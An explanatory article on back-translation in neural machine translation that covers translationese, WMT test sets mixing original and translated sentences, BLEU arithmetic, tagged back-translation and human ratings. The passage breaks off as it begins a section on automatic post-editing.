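# Translationese and inflated evaluation scores from back-translated training data

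## What are back-translation, translationese and two-way test sets?

Back-translation is a way of making extra training data for machine translation. A translation system normally learns from bitext, which consists of sentence pairs produced by human translators, with one sentence in the source language (which the system translates from) and one in the target language (which it translates into). Bitext is scarce and expensive, while ordinary text is plentiful in most large languages. In back-translation, a machine translates ordinary target-language sentences into the source language. The new system then trains with the machine's sentence as its input and the human-written sentence as the output it should learn to produce.

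Back-translation became a standard part of strong translation systems, but a dispute later arose over how its benefits were measured. Developers had judged it mostly by BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap between a system's output and a human translation, and the BLEU gains turned out to come mainly from test sentences whose source side was itself a translation. Translated text differs in small, measurable ways from text written directly in the same language, and for years the standard tests mixed the two. Whether the gains carry over to the text people want translated depends on how the training data, the test set and the score interact. A similar question has since come up about language assistants trained on machine-generated text.

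### Training on machine-made source sentences

Bojar and Tamchyna introduced back-translation in 2011 for older, phrase-based translation systems. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) applied it to neural systems in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*.

1. They trained a system in the reverse direction, German to English, on 4.2 million human-translated sentence pairs.
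2. With it they translated 3.6 million German sentences, drawn at random from a news collection of 160 million, into English.
3. They added the new pairs to the human bitext, with the machine-made English as source and the original German as target.
4. They trained the English-to-German system on the mixture, without marking which pairs were which.

In experiments by Sennrich and colleagues, extra German text helped more when each sentence was paired with a machine-translated source sentence. When they used a dummy token as the source instead, a single system gained only about half a BLEU point, and too many such examples made the network lose its dependence on the source sentence. With machine-translated sources, the same kind of system rose from 19.9 to 22.7 BLEU on the 2014 news test and from 22.8 to 25.7 on the 2015 test.

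The machine-made English contains mistakes, but it is only the input, and the system still learns to write German from human-written text. The method therefore tolerates errors fairly well. When Sennrich and colleagues used a cruder search in the reverse system, that system's score fell from 25.0 to 22.3, but the final English-to-German system lost only about half a point. Some of the benefit also comes without new text. In a Turkish-to-English experiment, back-translating the English side of the existing bitext added 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.7 for fresh English news.

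Later systems used far more back-translated data. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) studied an English-to-German system trained on 226 million back-translated sentences and 5.18 million human-translated sentence pairs, a ratio of more than forty to one.

In forward translation, a source-to-target system translates natural source-language text, and the next system trains on the resulting pairs. The target side is therefore synthetic, whereas in back-translation the source side is. Forward translation is a form of self-training, since the model learns to reproduce the output of a similar model, and its training targets contain that model's errors and recurring patterns.

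### How translated text differs

Even a good translation tends to differ from text written directly in the same language. The difference is usually called translationese, a term that goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of novels translated from English into Swedish. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes four tendencies. Translators simplify, prefer standard phrasing to unusual phrasing (normalisation), spell out what the original left implicit (explicitation), and carry over wording and structure from the source language (interference). *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) adds, from earlier work by the linguist Mona Baker, that translators avoid repetition and sometimes exaggerate features of the target language. Such exaggeration conflicts with interference, so translationese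 is better thought of as a set of tendencies than as one uniform dialect.

A translator might well render the German sentence "Die Regierung beschloss gestern, die Steuern auf Benzin zu senken" as "The government decided yesterday to lower the taxes on petrol". This is correct, but it follows the German in putting "yesterday" after the verb and in using the phrase "taxes on petrol". A reporter writing the sentence from scratch in English would more likely write "Yesterday the government decided to cut petrol taxes".

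Translation leaves traces that can be counted in large samples of text. For *Original or Translated?*, Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022) built the CausalMT corpus from European Parliament speeches, using the record of each speaker's original language to tell originals from translations. In equal-sized samples of the German–English material, translated German had 113,000 distinct words and original German had 119,000. Translations also had fewer distinct words in the other languages, except for Spanish translated from French, which had slightly more than the Spanish originals (48,000 against 47,000). Translations were also wordier. There were 1.13 English words for every German word when the English was the translation, and 1.04 when it was the original. Passive constructions appeared in 14.94% of the English samples translated from Spanish, against 11.49% of the original English samples in the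 same language pair. The originals and translations in each comparison come from different speeches, so some of the difference may come from the speakers and topics.

Translationese is hard to detect in a single sentence. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, trained classifiers on grammatical and other structural features of English and German parliamentary text. The classifiers' macro-F1 scores were between 74% and 84% on whole documents but only about 56% to 61% on single segments, where guessing would give about 50%.

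In the same study, Kunilovskaya suggests that one reason translators produce translationese is that they put content before naturalness in hard passages, because a rendering close to the source takes less effort. She tested this by predicting each segment's "translatedness", meaning the classifier's probability that it was a translation, from measures of difficulty such as the complexity of the source sentence and the number of competing ways to translate its words. Difficulty explained between 6% and 21% of the variance, so on these figures it is part of the explanation but not the larger part. The highest figure was for written translation from English into German, while from German into English it never passed 10%. In simultaneous interpreting, some of the relations reversed. More complex source sentences went with less translationese, perhaps because interpreters under time pressure have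 to rephrase.

Researchers knew before neural translation that scores depend on which text is original and which is translated. As Zhang and Toral recount, Kurokawa and colleagues found in 2009 that French-to-English systems did better when trained on text that humans had translated from French into English than on text translated the other way. In 2012 Lembersky and colleagues got better results by training the language model, the component of a statistical system that scores how much output reads like the target language, on translated text rather than originals. Back-translated pairs have a translated source and a natural target, the arrangement that did worse in 2009. But those older studies relied mostly on BLEU, as Edunov and colleagues point out, and may have tuned their systems towards the style of translated references.

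### What BLEU counts

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002. It compares a system's output with a human-made text, the reference, by counting shared word sequences of one to four words, called n-grams. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the number of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the output. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so an output consisting of "the" ten times gains nothing from the repetition. The score is then

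BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The last factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few words that are likely to be correct. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. In practice the counts are totals over a whole test set, but the arithmetic is easier to follow on one sentence.

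The reference is the translator's version above, "the government decided yesterday to lower the taxes on petrol", ignoring capitals and punctuation. Two systems each produce ten words, the same number as the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the government decided yesterday to lower the tax on petrol | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 70.7 |
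| yesterday the government decided to cut the taxes on petrol | 9/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 40.5 |

Both outputs are correct, and each contains one word that the reference lacks. The second loses thirty points because it moves "yesterday" to the front and makes its substitution at a different place, so fewer of its longer word sequences match the reference. If anything, it is the more natural English. With a single reference per sentence, as in the news tests, BLEU measures closeness to one translator's choices. When that translator followed the source closely, a system that does the same scores higher.

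### Test sets that serve both directions

Most of the published evidence on back-translation comes from the news tests of WMT, the annual Workshop (later Conference) on Machine Translation, whose organisers have many research groups translate the same articles. Until 2013 the organisers took about 500 sentences from each of the six languages involved and translated them into all the others. A French-to-English test therefore consisted largely of sentences first written in Czech, German or another third language. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes the method that replaced this one. For each pairing of English with another language, the organisers had about 1,500 English sentences translated into the other language and about 1,500 sentences from the other language translated into English. Together, these gave 3,003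 sentence pairs for most languages and 2,507 for Hindi.

The design remained in use through 2018, though the test sets varied in size. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) list 2,000 pairs for Estonian and 3,981 for Chinese. They also note that most of that year's entrants reported using back-translated data. The design was attractive because it saved money. Graham and colleagues explain that one pooled set could test both English to German and German to English, so a single round of translation covered both tests.

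The drawback was that each test had two different halves. In the source-original half, someone wrote the source sentence and a translator made the reference. In the target-original half, someone wrote the reference and a translator made the source sentence, so the system receives a translation and has to recover the original. The halves swap when the translation direction is reversed, so sentences from English newspapers are source-original for an English-to-German system and target-original for a German-to-English one. The test files label each document with its original language, so anyone can separate the halves afterwards, but the headline score covered both.

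Edunov and colleagues write X for natural text in the source language and Y for natural text in the target language. One star marks a translation, and two stars mark a translation of a translation. The table lists the two halves of a test set alongside the two kinds of synthetic training data.

| Sentence pairs | Source side | Target side |
|---|---|---|
| Source-original half | X, natural | Y*, human translation |
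| Target-original half | X*, human translation | Y, natural |
| Back-translated training data | machine translation | natural |
| Forward-translated training data | natural | machine translation |

Back-translated training pairs and the target-original half have the same layout. This resemblance first made the BLEU gains look suspect, but it does not settle the matter because the halves also differ in content. English and German newspapers cover different stories, and one half may be harder. To control for this, Edunov and colleagues had professional translators turn Y* back into the source language, which gives X**, a translated version of X with the same content and the same reference. Scoring a system on both X and X** then changes only the style of the input. They also had X* translated back into the target language to obtain Y**, a translated alternative to the natural reference Y.

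### Direct assessment by human raters

WMT long relied on ranking for human judgement. In 2014, judges ranked five anonymous outputs for a sentence, and the organisers kept only which output ranked higher in each pair, not by how much. Such data cannot show whether a system does better on one half of a test set than on the other. Direct assessment, the official method from 2017, allows that comparison because a rater scores one translation at a time, moving a slider between 0 and 100 according to how adequately it expresses the meaning of the reference shown beside it.

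Because some raters are generous and others strict, the organisers standardise the ratings. They subtract the rater's mean from each rating and divide the result by the rater's standard deviation. A mark of 80 becomes +1 if the rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, but 0 if the rater averages 80. A system's score is the average of these values over its sentences. To catch careless raters, the organisers mix in deliberately damaged translations and discard the work of crowd workers who do not reliably give them lower scores. In 2018, 37% of the crowd workers passed this test, compared with 93% of the researchers who took it.

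Raters in this standard version need to know only the target language, but they judge against the reference, which is itself a translation in the source-original half of the test set. Source-based direct assessment instead shows bilingual raters the source sentence, so the scores do not depend on the wording of a reference. Edunov and colleagues used this as their main measure. They collected three ratings per sentence from professional translators and repeated the rating when the three scores differed by more than 30 points.

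## On which test sentences does back-translation raise BLEU?

In systems with plenty of human-translated training data, back-translation raises BLEU mainly on the target-original half of a test set, where the input is itself a translation. On the source-original half, where the input was originally written in the source language, the score has usually changed little or dropped. Studies from 2019 and 2020 agree on this pattern, but the drops they report range from zero to twelve points. Differences in how each team generated its synthetic sentences probably explain much of that range. Systems with very little human-translated data, however, can gain on both halves.

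### Large systems, half by half

Edunov and colleagues compared systems trained only on bitext with systems that also used back-translation, in four translation directions. Their English-to-German back-translation system had more than forty back-translated sentences for every human-translated pair. The other three had 26 or 27.7 million human-translated pairs, plus 424 million back-translated sentences for translation into English and 76 million for translation into Russian. Each half of the test contained 500 sentences, and professional translators wrote new references for the source-original half.

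For English to German, the team generated the synthetic English by sampling. A translation system gives every possible next word a probability. Beam search, the usual method, extends several promising partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable complete one. Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, which makes the output more varied but less accurate.

| Direction | Source-original: bitext only | With BT | Change | Target-original: bitext only | With BT | Change |
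|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −1.4 | 31.3 | 38.9 | +7.6 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −1.7 | 43.0 | 48.7 | +5.7 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | +0.6 | 40.5 | 50.6 | +10.1 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −2.6 | 31.8 | 40.3 | +8.5 |

The gains on target-original sentences are large in every direction, but the changes on source-original sentences are small and depend on who wrote the reference. When Edunov and colleagues used WMT's own references instead of the new ones, the English-to-German result went from a loss of 1.4 BLEU to a gain of 1.2, and the Russian-to-English loss shrank from 2.6 to 1.2. Each half has only 500 sentences, so it is safer to conclude that back-translation produced no clear BLEU gain on natural input than that it lowered BLEU.

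Barry Haddow, one of the WMT organisers, first noticed the discrepancy in the 2018 results. Edunov and colleagues list the scores of sixteen English-to-German systems from that year on each half. Facebook's entry, which relied on large-scale sampled back-translation, scored 45.8 on the source-original half and 46.1 on the target-original half. Twelve of the other fifteen systems scored 6.8 to 16.8 points lower on the target-original half. Facebook came first on target-original sentences, four points ahead of the next system, but tenth on source-original ones. These results show how much a ranking can depend on the mix of sentences in the test, but they are not a controlled comparison, because the systems differed in many ways and most of that year's entrants used some back-translated data.

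*APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (Freitag, Caswell and Roy, 2019), a paper about software that corrects machine translations, includes a cleaner comparison for the same language pair. The researchers trained one English-to-German system on 5 million human-translated pairs and another on the same pairs plus 216.5 million back-translated sentences. They added noise to the synthetic English by deleting, blanking out and shuffling some of the words. Averaged over the 2014 to 2017 tests, BLEU rose by 6.7 points on the target-original half (from 27.7 to 34.4) and by 1.2 points on the source-original half (from 33.1 to 34.3), where the input is natural English. The whole-test average rose by 3.5 points, almost three times the gain on natural input. In this comparison, scores on natural input did rise in each of the four years.

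### What a pooled score can hide

The pooled score can also rise while the score on natural input falls. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, trained French-to-English systems on 35.8 million human-translated pairs plus either 49.8 million English news sentences back-translated into French or 46.1 million French news sentences forward-translated into English. They generated each synthetic set twice by sampling, once with a recurrent neural network (RNN) and once with a Transformer, the design that replaced it. The final systems were all Transformers.

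The results on the 2012 news test, with the RNN's synthetic data, were as follows.

| Part of the test | Bitext only | With back-translation | Change | With forward translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original (written in French) | 37.3 | 34.6 | −2.7 | 38.3 | +1.0 |
| Target-original (written in English) | 34.5 | 39.0 | +4.5 | 33.0 | −1.5 |
| Whole test | 35.9 | 36.9 | +1.0 | 35.6 | −0.3 |

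The bottom row shows a gain of one BLEU point from back-translation, but the system trained with it scored 2.7 points lower on the kind of text found in French newspapers. The whole-test change is close to 0.9, the midpoint of the changes on the two halves. It can differ from the midpoint because BLEU totals its counts over the whole test, so a half with more words weighs more.

On all six tests from 2008 to 2013, RNN back-translation raised the whole-test score by 0.8 to 2.1 points and lowered the source-original score by 0.1 to 2.7 points, with the largest loss in 2012. The Transformer's back-translations also raised every whole-test score, but they lowered the source-original scores more, by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

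Forward translation had the opposite effect. With the RNN's data, it raised the source-original score on five of the six tests, by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and lowered the target-original score on all six, by 1.3 to 2.3. The whole-test score fell every time. A developer who relied on whole-test BLEU would have discarded forward translation, even though it usually raised BLEU on natural input.

The case for forward translation is weaker than this suggests. Bogoychev and Sennrich's Transformer scored about one point lower than their RNN when translating French into English, and its forward translations raised the source-original score on only two of the six tests. Their human raters did not prefer the forward-translation system on either half.

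The same split appears in Bogoychev and Sennrich's smaller Finnish-to-English experiment, which had 3.1 million human-translated pairs and 14.5 million back-translated sentences. On the 2015 to 2017 tests, back-translation by a Transformer lowered BLEU by 1.1 to 2.0 points on sentences originally written in Finnish and raised it by 5.2 to 7.7 points on sentences originally written in English.

### Losses of up to twelve points

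Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, found much larger losses. They trained systems in both directions between English and German, with 5.2 million human-translated sentence pairs, and between English and French, with 32.8 million. They added to each training set 25 million back-translated news sentences, generated by beam search without noise, and scored every system on up to nine years of WMT tests.

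BLEU on source-original text fell in all 32 comparisons. The smallest loss was 0.9 points, and the largest was 12.1, for English to French on the 2014 test, where the score fell from 38.2 to 26.1. That loss grew to 17.6 points when the back-translated data increased from 25 million to 76.6 million sentences. The largest gain on translated input was 10.4 points, for German to English on the 2018 test.

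However, Marie and colleagues' category of translated input covers different kinds of sentences in older and newer tests. They separated sentences originally written in the source language from all others, which they called "non-original". In tests from 2014 onwards, the non-original sentences are the half originally written in the target language. In older tests, most of them were originally written in a third language, so both the source and the reference are translations.

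On the tests up to 2013, back-translation changed BLEU on non-original sentences by between −1.7 and +2.5 points. On the tests from 2014 to 2018, it always raised BLEU on these sentences, by 1.9 to 10.4 points. Marie and colleagues suggest that translationese may differ from one year's test to the next, but the change in the make-up of the tests is a simpler explanation. When Bogoychev and Sennrich removed the third-language sentences from the French–English tests of 2008 to 2013, they found gains of at least 2.5 points on the target-original sentences of every test. So a translated input does not seem to be enough to produce the gain if the reference is also a translation. The two extreme figures, −12.1 and +10.4, are unaffected by this problem because both come from tests without third-language text.

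The table below sets the studies side by side. For Marie and colleagues it includes only tests from 2014 onwards.

| Study | Human-translated pairs | Back-translated sentences | Method of generating them | Change, source-original | Change, target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edunov and colleagues | 5.2 to 27.7 million | 76 to 424 million | sampling (English to German) | −2.6 to +0.6 | +5.7 to +10.1 |
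| Freitag and colleagues | 5 million | 216.5 million | noise added | +0.5 to +1.9 | +5.8 to +7.7 |
| Bogoychev and Sennrich, French to English | 35.8 million | 49.8 million | sampling | −3.3 to −0.1 | +2.5 to +6.0 |
| Marie and colleagues | 5.2 or 32.8 million | 25 million | beam search | −12.1 to −1.0 | +1.9 to +10.4 |

Systems trained on plain beam search output show the heaviest losses on natural input, and only those trained with added noise show consistent gains. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) found a similar pattern in pooled scores, where sampling and noise gave better final systems than beam search except when training data were scarce. The studies in the table also differ in languages, model size and test sentences, so comparing them only suggests that the generation method matters. The tagging experiments below give more direct evidence.

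### Systems with little training data

Back-translation also helped with natural input when human translations were very scarce. Marie and colleagues repeated their experiment with only 200,000 human-translated pairs and 1 million back-translated sentences. BLEU rose on source-original text in every comparison, by 0.7 to 12.4 points. On the remaining text, it rose by 2.1 to 21.1 points.

They explain that 200,000 sentences are too few for a system to learn the target language properly, so having five times as much text in that language helps however flawed the synthetic side is. They also suggest that the back-translations were too poor to resemble human translationese, so the system had little translationese to overfit to.

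On every low-resource test from 2014 to 2018, however, the target-original half still gained more than the source-original half. For German to English in 2018, the gains were 21.1 and 10.7 points respectively, and the whole-test gain was 16.4. The whole-test score therefore overstated how much back-translation helped with natural input, although it did help.

When Bogoychev and Sennrich trained Estonian-to-English systems on 0.9 million human-translated pairs and 2.9 million back-translated sentences, the quality of the back-translations determined whether BLEU rose or fell on source-original test sentences, those first written in Estonian. Back-translations from a Transformer that scored 18 BLEU from English to Estonian raised it by 2.8 points on one test and 2.1 on another, while those from an RNN that scored 12 lowered it by 0.9 and 1.5. On target-original sentences, BLEU rose with both,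 by 7.4 to 9.2 points with the Transformer's data and by 2.2 to 3.0 with the RNN's. Forward translation was even more sensitive to the quality of the system that produced the training data. A difference of only 2 BLEU points between two such systems led to an average difference of 3.2 points between the final ones.

### Marking the synthetic sentences with a tag

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, proposed a simple remedy. They put one reserved token at the start of every back-translated source sentence and left the human-translated pairs unchanged. The system processes the token like any other word, so it can learn that sentences with the token behave differently from those without it. At translation time the user's text has no token, so the system handles it like the human-translated pairs.

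Caswell and colleagues came to this idea by asking why deleting and shuffling words in the synthetic sentences improves the final system, even though it makes those sentences worse. The usual explanation was that this noise makes the source side more varied. They suspected that it only makes synthetic sentences recognisable, so that the system can learn the target language from them without also learning to translate in their word-for-word style. If so, an explicit mark should work as well as noise.

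They tested this on English to German, with about 5 million human-translated pairs and 24 million back-translated sentences. Averaged over the 2013 to 2018 tests, the bitext-only system scored 32.1. Plain back-translation brought it to 33.1, noised back-translation to 34.7 and tagged back-translation to 34.8. Noise and a tag together gave 34.5, no better than either alone. Two further checks support their explanation:

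- They trained systems on back-translated data alone, with no human-translated pairs to tell apart from it. Noise then lowered the average score by about one point, which it should not have done if the variety itself were useful.
- They added noise to the human-translated pairs as well, so that noise no longer distinguished the two kinds of data. The average fell to 32.1, and putting a tag on the back-translated sentences raised it again by about 1.5 points.

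The tag was also the safer choice across language pairs. For English to Romanian, with 0.6 million human-translated pairs, noise did slightly worse than plain back-translation (32.0 against 32.6 BLEU), while the tag did slightly better (33.0). For English to French, with 41 million pairs, plain back-translation lowered BLEU by 3.6 points on average, while tagged back-translation raised it by 1.3. Caswell and colleagues also tagged forward-translated data, but the tags made no real difference.

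These scores are all pooled, so they do not show which sentences benefited. Marie and colleagues reported separate scores for different groups of sentences. The table gives the change from the bitext-only system on four of their tests.

| Direction and test | Source-original, no tag | Source-original, tag | Target-original, no tag | Target-original, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2018 | −5.9 | +0.8 | +3.8 | +4.3 |
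| German to English, 2018 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +10.4 | +7.0 |
| English to French, 2014 | −12.1 | +1.5 | +6.1 | +3.0 |
| French to English, 2014 | −4.7 | 0.0 | +5.6 | +2.5 |

The tag removed nearly all the damage on natural input. Across all 32 comparisons, the change on source-original text was between −1.0 and +1.5 points, and the tagged system scored higher than the untagged one every time. Since nothing else about the training data had changed, most of the original loss must have come from mixing unmarked synthetic sentences with human-translated ones. This is also the best evidence that other teams lost less because of how they generated their synthetic sentences, since sampling and noise both leave traces that a system could use to recognise them.

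Even with tagging, the gains remained uneven. For English to German, the gain on the whole test was 2.4 points, three times the gain on natural input. In three of the four directions, the tagged system also gained less than the untagged one on translated input. For English to French, Marie and colleagues got their best results by using the tagged system for sentences originally written in English and the untagged one for the rest. This raised the whole-test score for 2015 to 37.8, compared with 36.0 for the tagged system alone. Choosing between systems this way makes sense when the test sentences are labeled by original language, but it would seldom help someone translating ordinary text.

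Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, report a similar imbalance. Their English-to-German system with 24 million tagged back-translations scored 1.0 BLEU point higher than the bitext-only system on the source-original half and 6.7 points higher on the target-original half. For English to French, with 39 million back-translations, the gains were 1.3 and 3.0 points.

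With only 200,000 human-translated pairs, the tag raised the source-original score on every test in three of the four directions, by 0.3 to 2.8 BLEU points over untagged back-translation. It did not raise scores consistently for English to French or on translated input. Marie and colleagues call the tag's effect in this setting negligible, which is a little too dismissive.

*The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) justifies its use of tags by citing the finding that back-translation mainly helps with target-original sentences. It reports that tagged back-translation added 1.9 BLEU points to an already competitive system, but does not break that gain down by original language.

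### Adding the tag to the input at translation time

Another experiment is to add the tag to ordinary sentences before a system trained with tags translates them. The system then handles them as though they were back-translated. The system and the test stay the same, so any change in BLEU comes from the tag.

Caswell and colleagues tried this on English to German, and the average score over the 2013 to 2017 tests fell from 33.2 to 30.3. They saw no clear reason for the drop. Tagging the input led to somewhat more copying, with 10.7% of the output words also appearing in the source, compared with 8.9% without the tag. It also raised the share of outputs in English instead of German from 1.2% to 2.7%. But most of the translations were only a little worse.

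The tag's effect on BLEU depends largely on whether a test sentence was originally written in the source or the target language. Riley and colleagues found that the tag lowered BLEU on source-original sentences, by 2.4 points for English to French and 3.8 for English to German, and raised it on target-original sentences, by 2.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Marie and colleagues found the same pattern on a wider set of tests. Adding the tag to source-original input lowered the score in all eight of their comparisons, by 2.0 to 11.1 points. Adding it to the remaining sentences raised the score in six of eight, by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

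Both exceptions come from the 2012 test, one for French to English and one for English to French. Marie and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between the translationese in that test and that in the back-translated data. In the older tests, including 2012, most non-original sentences come from a third language and have a translated reference. A system that treats its input as back-translated will tend to produce text like the natural target sentences in its back-translated training pairs, and such text scores lower against a translated reference than against a natural one.

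Riley and colleagues similarly see the tag as a rough label for the style of the target side, because the targets of back-translated pairs are nearly all natural text while those of human-translated pairs are often translations. They also tried tags on a system trained only on human-translated pairs. They trained a classifier on natural text and machine translations, used it to guess whether the target side of each pair was natural, and tagged the pairs accordingly. For English to French, requesting natural rather than translated-style output lowered BLEU by 2.3 points on the source-original half and raised it by 2.5 on the target-original half. So a change in output style can have opposite effects on BLEU in the two halves even when the translation system has seen no back-translated pairs.

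### Translators built on large language models

These results are several years old and come from networks trained from scratch for a single task. Many current translators are large language models (LLMs) already trained on a great deal of text in the target language. That could make back-translation less useful for major languages, since it mainly provides extra target-language text. No published study seems to break down the back-translation gains of LLM-based translators by the original language of the test sentences.

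*Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) bears on the low-resource exception. The researchers adapted general-purpose models with 3 billion parameters to languages the models handled badly, using 1,000 human-translated pairs and 40,000 further sentences in each language. During training, the model translates one of these sentences into the other language, then learns to recover the original from its own translation.

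Bathla and colleagues measured quality mainly with XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that scores translations, rather than BLEU. On English to Odia, a language of eastern India, a Llama model's score rose from 42.1 with the human-translated pairs alone to 66.3 with sampled back-translations and 72.6 with beam search. From Odia to English, it rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with sampling and 63.0 with beam search. Beam search was therefore the better choice, as *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* had found for small systems in 2018. The gain also depended on how well the model already handled the language. For translation into Hindi, sampled back-translation improved the score by only 3% for the Llama model, which was already good at Hindi, but by 72% for a Qwen model that was weak at it.

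Forward translation failed in this setting. After the Llama model trained on its own translations into Odia for three rounds, 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script, and most were in English. This is an extreme case of the sensitivity to quality that Bogoychev and Sennrich saw with Estonian.

These results don't show whether back-translation helps as much on natural input as on translated input. Bathla and colleagues report results by translation direction, but an Odia-to-English test can contain sentences first written in either language. Most of their extra sentences came from collections of translated pairs, so some of the supposedly natural targets may be translations themselves.

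Other recent studies cover related topics. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) compares forward translation and back-translation by an LLM between German and Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. It keeps the LLM, the prompt and the final translation model fixed and varies which language the synthetic text is in. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports translationese in more than 34% of the examples it sampled from data used to fine-tune LLMs for translation.

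The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. WMT test sets since 2019 contain only source-original sentences, but swapping the source and target sides of the test set for the opposite direction gives target-original pairs. Edunov and colleagues did this for Russian.

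## Do human readers see the same pattern?

Human raters mostly do not see the pattern in BLEU scores, which rose sharply with back-translation only on translated input. In ratings of the same systems, back-translation improved the translation of natural input about as much as that of translated input, and sometimes more. The clearest improvement was in how naturally the translations read. It is less certain that they also became more accurate.

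### Ratings by professional translators

Edunov and colleagues had professional translators rate the same outputs for which they reported BLEU. The translators used source-based direct assessment, scoring how correct and complete each translation was without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows how much BLEU and the standardised rating change when back-translated data is added.

| Direction | Source-original: BLEU | Source-original: rating | Target-original: BLEU | Target-original: rating |
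|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

All eight rating gains are statistically significant at the 5% level. A gain of 0.1 is a tenth of a rater's standard deviation, so for a rater whose marks have a standard deviation of 20, the gains on natural input are 2 to 6 marks out of 100. In every direction, ratings rose at least as much on natural input as on translated input. The contrast is greatest for English to Russian, where the rating gain was three times as large on natural input, even though BLEU hardly changed on natural input and rose by ten points on translated input.

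Differences in content between the halves do not explain this. On X\*\*, the translated version of the natural source sentences, the rating gains were 0.08, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.17, in the order of the table. These are smaller than the gains on natural input, though only barely for German to English. Both systems got higher marks on X\*\* than on the natural sentences, so there may have been less room for improvement.

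To check the rating method, Edunov and colleagues repeated the English–German ratings with the reference shown instead of the source. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, though with so few systems the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 0.98.

Translated input raises human ratings of machine translation in general, whether or not a system uses back-translation. Zhang and Toral recalculated the WMT human scores from 2016 to 2018 for the best system in each of 17 translation directions. Scores on the source-original half were always lower than on the whole test, by 0.1 to 13.4 points out of 100. A test that includes translated input therefore makes systems look better than they are on natural input. In the ratings by Edunov and colleagues, the English-to-German bitext-only system also improved, from −0.18 to −0.05, when it received X\*\* instead of the natural sentences.

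### Fluency and meaning

Since these raters were marking correctness and completeness, Edunov and colleagues tested fluency separately. Native speakers compared 100 pairs of translations in each of three directions, without seeing the source or the system names. They judged the back-translation system more fluent in 50 pairs and the bitext-only system more fluent in 33 for English to German, 37 and 21 for English to Russian, and 28 and 16 for German to English. Excluding draws, back-translation won 60% to 64% of the comparisons. The published counts for German to English, including draws, add up to 107 rather than 100, so at least one must be wrong.

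Bogoychev and Sennrich measured fluency separately from adequacy, which is how much of the content a translation conveys. They sampled 504 sentences from each half of the French-to-English tests and had four native English speakers rate the outputs of three systems from 1 to 5. The raters saw only the translations when judging fluency, but also saw the reference when judging adequacy. The table also shows each system's average BLEU score over the six tests from 2008 to 2013.

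| Half and system | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original, bitext only | 37.3 | 4.18 | 3.87 |
| Source-original, back-translation | 36.0 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Source-original, forward translation | 38.0 | 4.10 | 3.60 |
| Target-original, bitext only | 35.2 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Target-original, back-translation | 39.5 | 4.14 | 4.10 |
| Target-original, forward translation | 33.6 | 3.98 | 3.70 |

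On natural input, the BLEU ranking of the three systems is the reverse of the fluency ranking, with forward translation first on BLEU and back-translation first on fluency. On the raters' scale, 3 meant "non-native English" and 4 meant "good English", so a reader would notice the gap between 3.60 and 4.05. Adequacy differed significantly only on translated input, where back-translation scored highest and forward translation lowest.

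The raters often disagreed. Bogoychev and Sennrich measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between raters averaged only 0.16 for fluency and 0.26 for adequacy. Raters were more consistent with themselves when they saw the same sentence twice, at 0.28 to 0.47 for fluency and 0.50 to 0.69 for adequacy. Because the raters did not know which system was which, random disagreement is unlikely to have produced the large fluency differences. But it could easily have hidden a small difference in adequacy, so the result for natural input does not prove that the systems were equally accurate.

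One published example shows how a better translation can lose BLEU points. The French sentence "Espérons que cela ne sera pas le cas" has the reference translation "Let us hope that this is not the case". The forward-translation system wrote "Let us hope that this will not be the case", and the back-translation system wrote "Hopefully that won't happen". The second translation is good English but shares almost no words with the reference.

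However, some of the lost BLEU points reflect real mistakes. In two of the six published examples with natural French input, the back-translation system copied the French sentence almost word for word instead of translating it. It also tended to add "he said" after quotations that didn't have it. Bogoychev and Sennrich never saw the forward-translation system copy natural French input. So although back-translation produces more fluent output on average, some of that output would be useless to an English reader.

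### A system that rewrites translations

An even larger conflict between BLEU and human ratings comes from automatic post-editing, in which a second model corrects the output of a translation system. For *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, the researchers built a German post-editor without using any human corrections:

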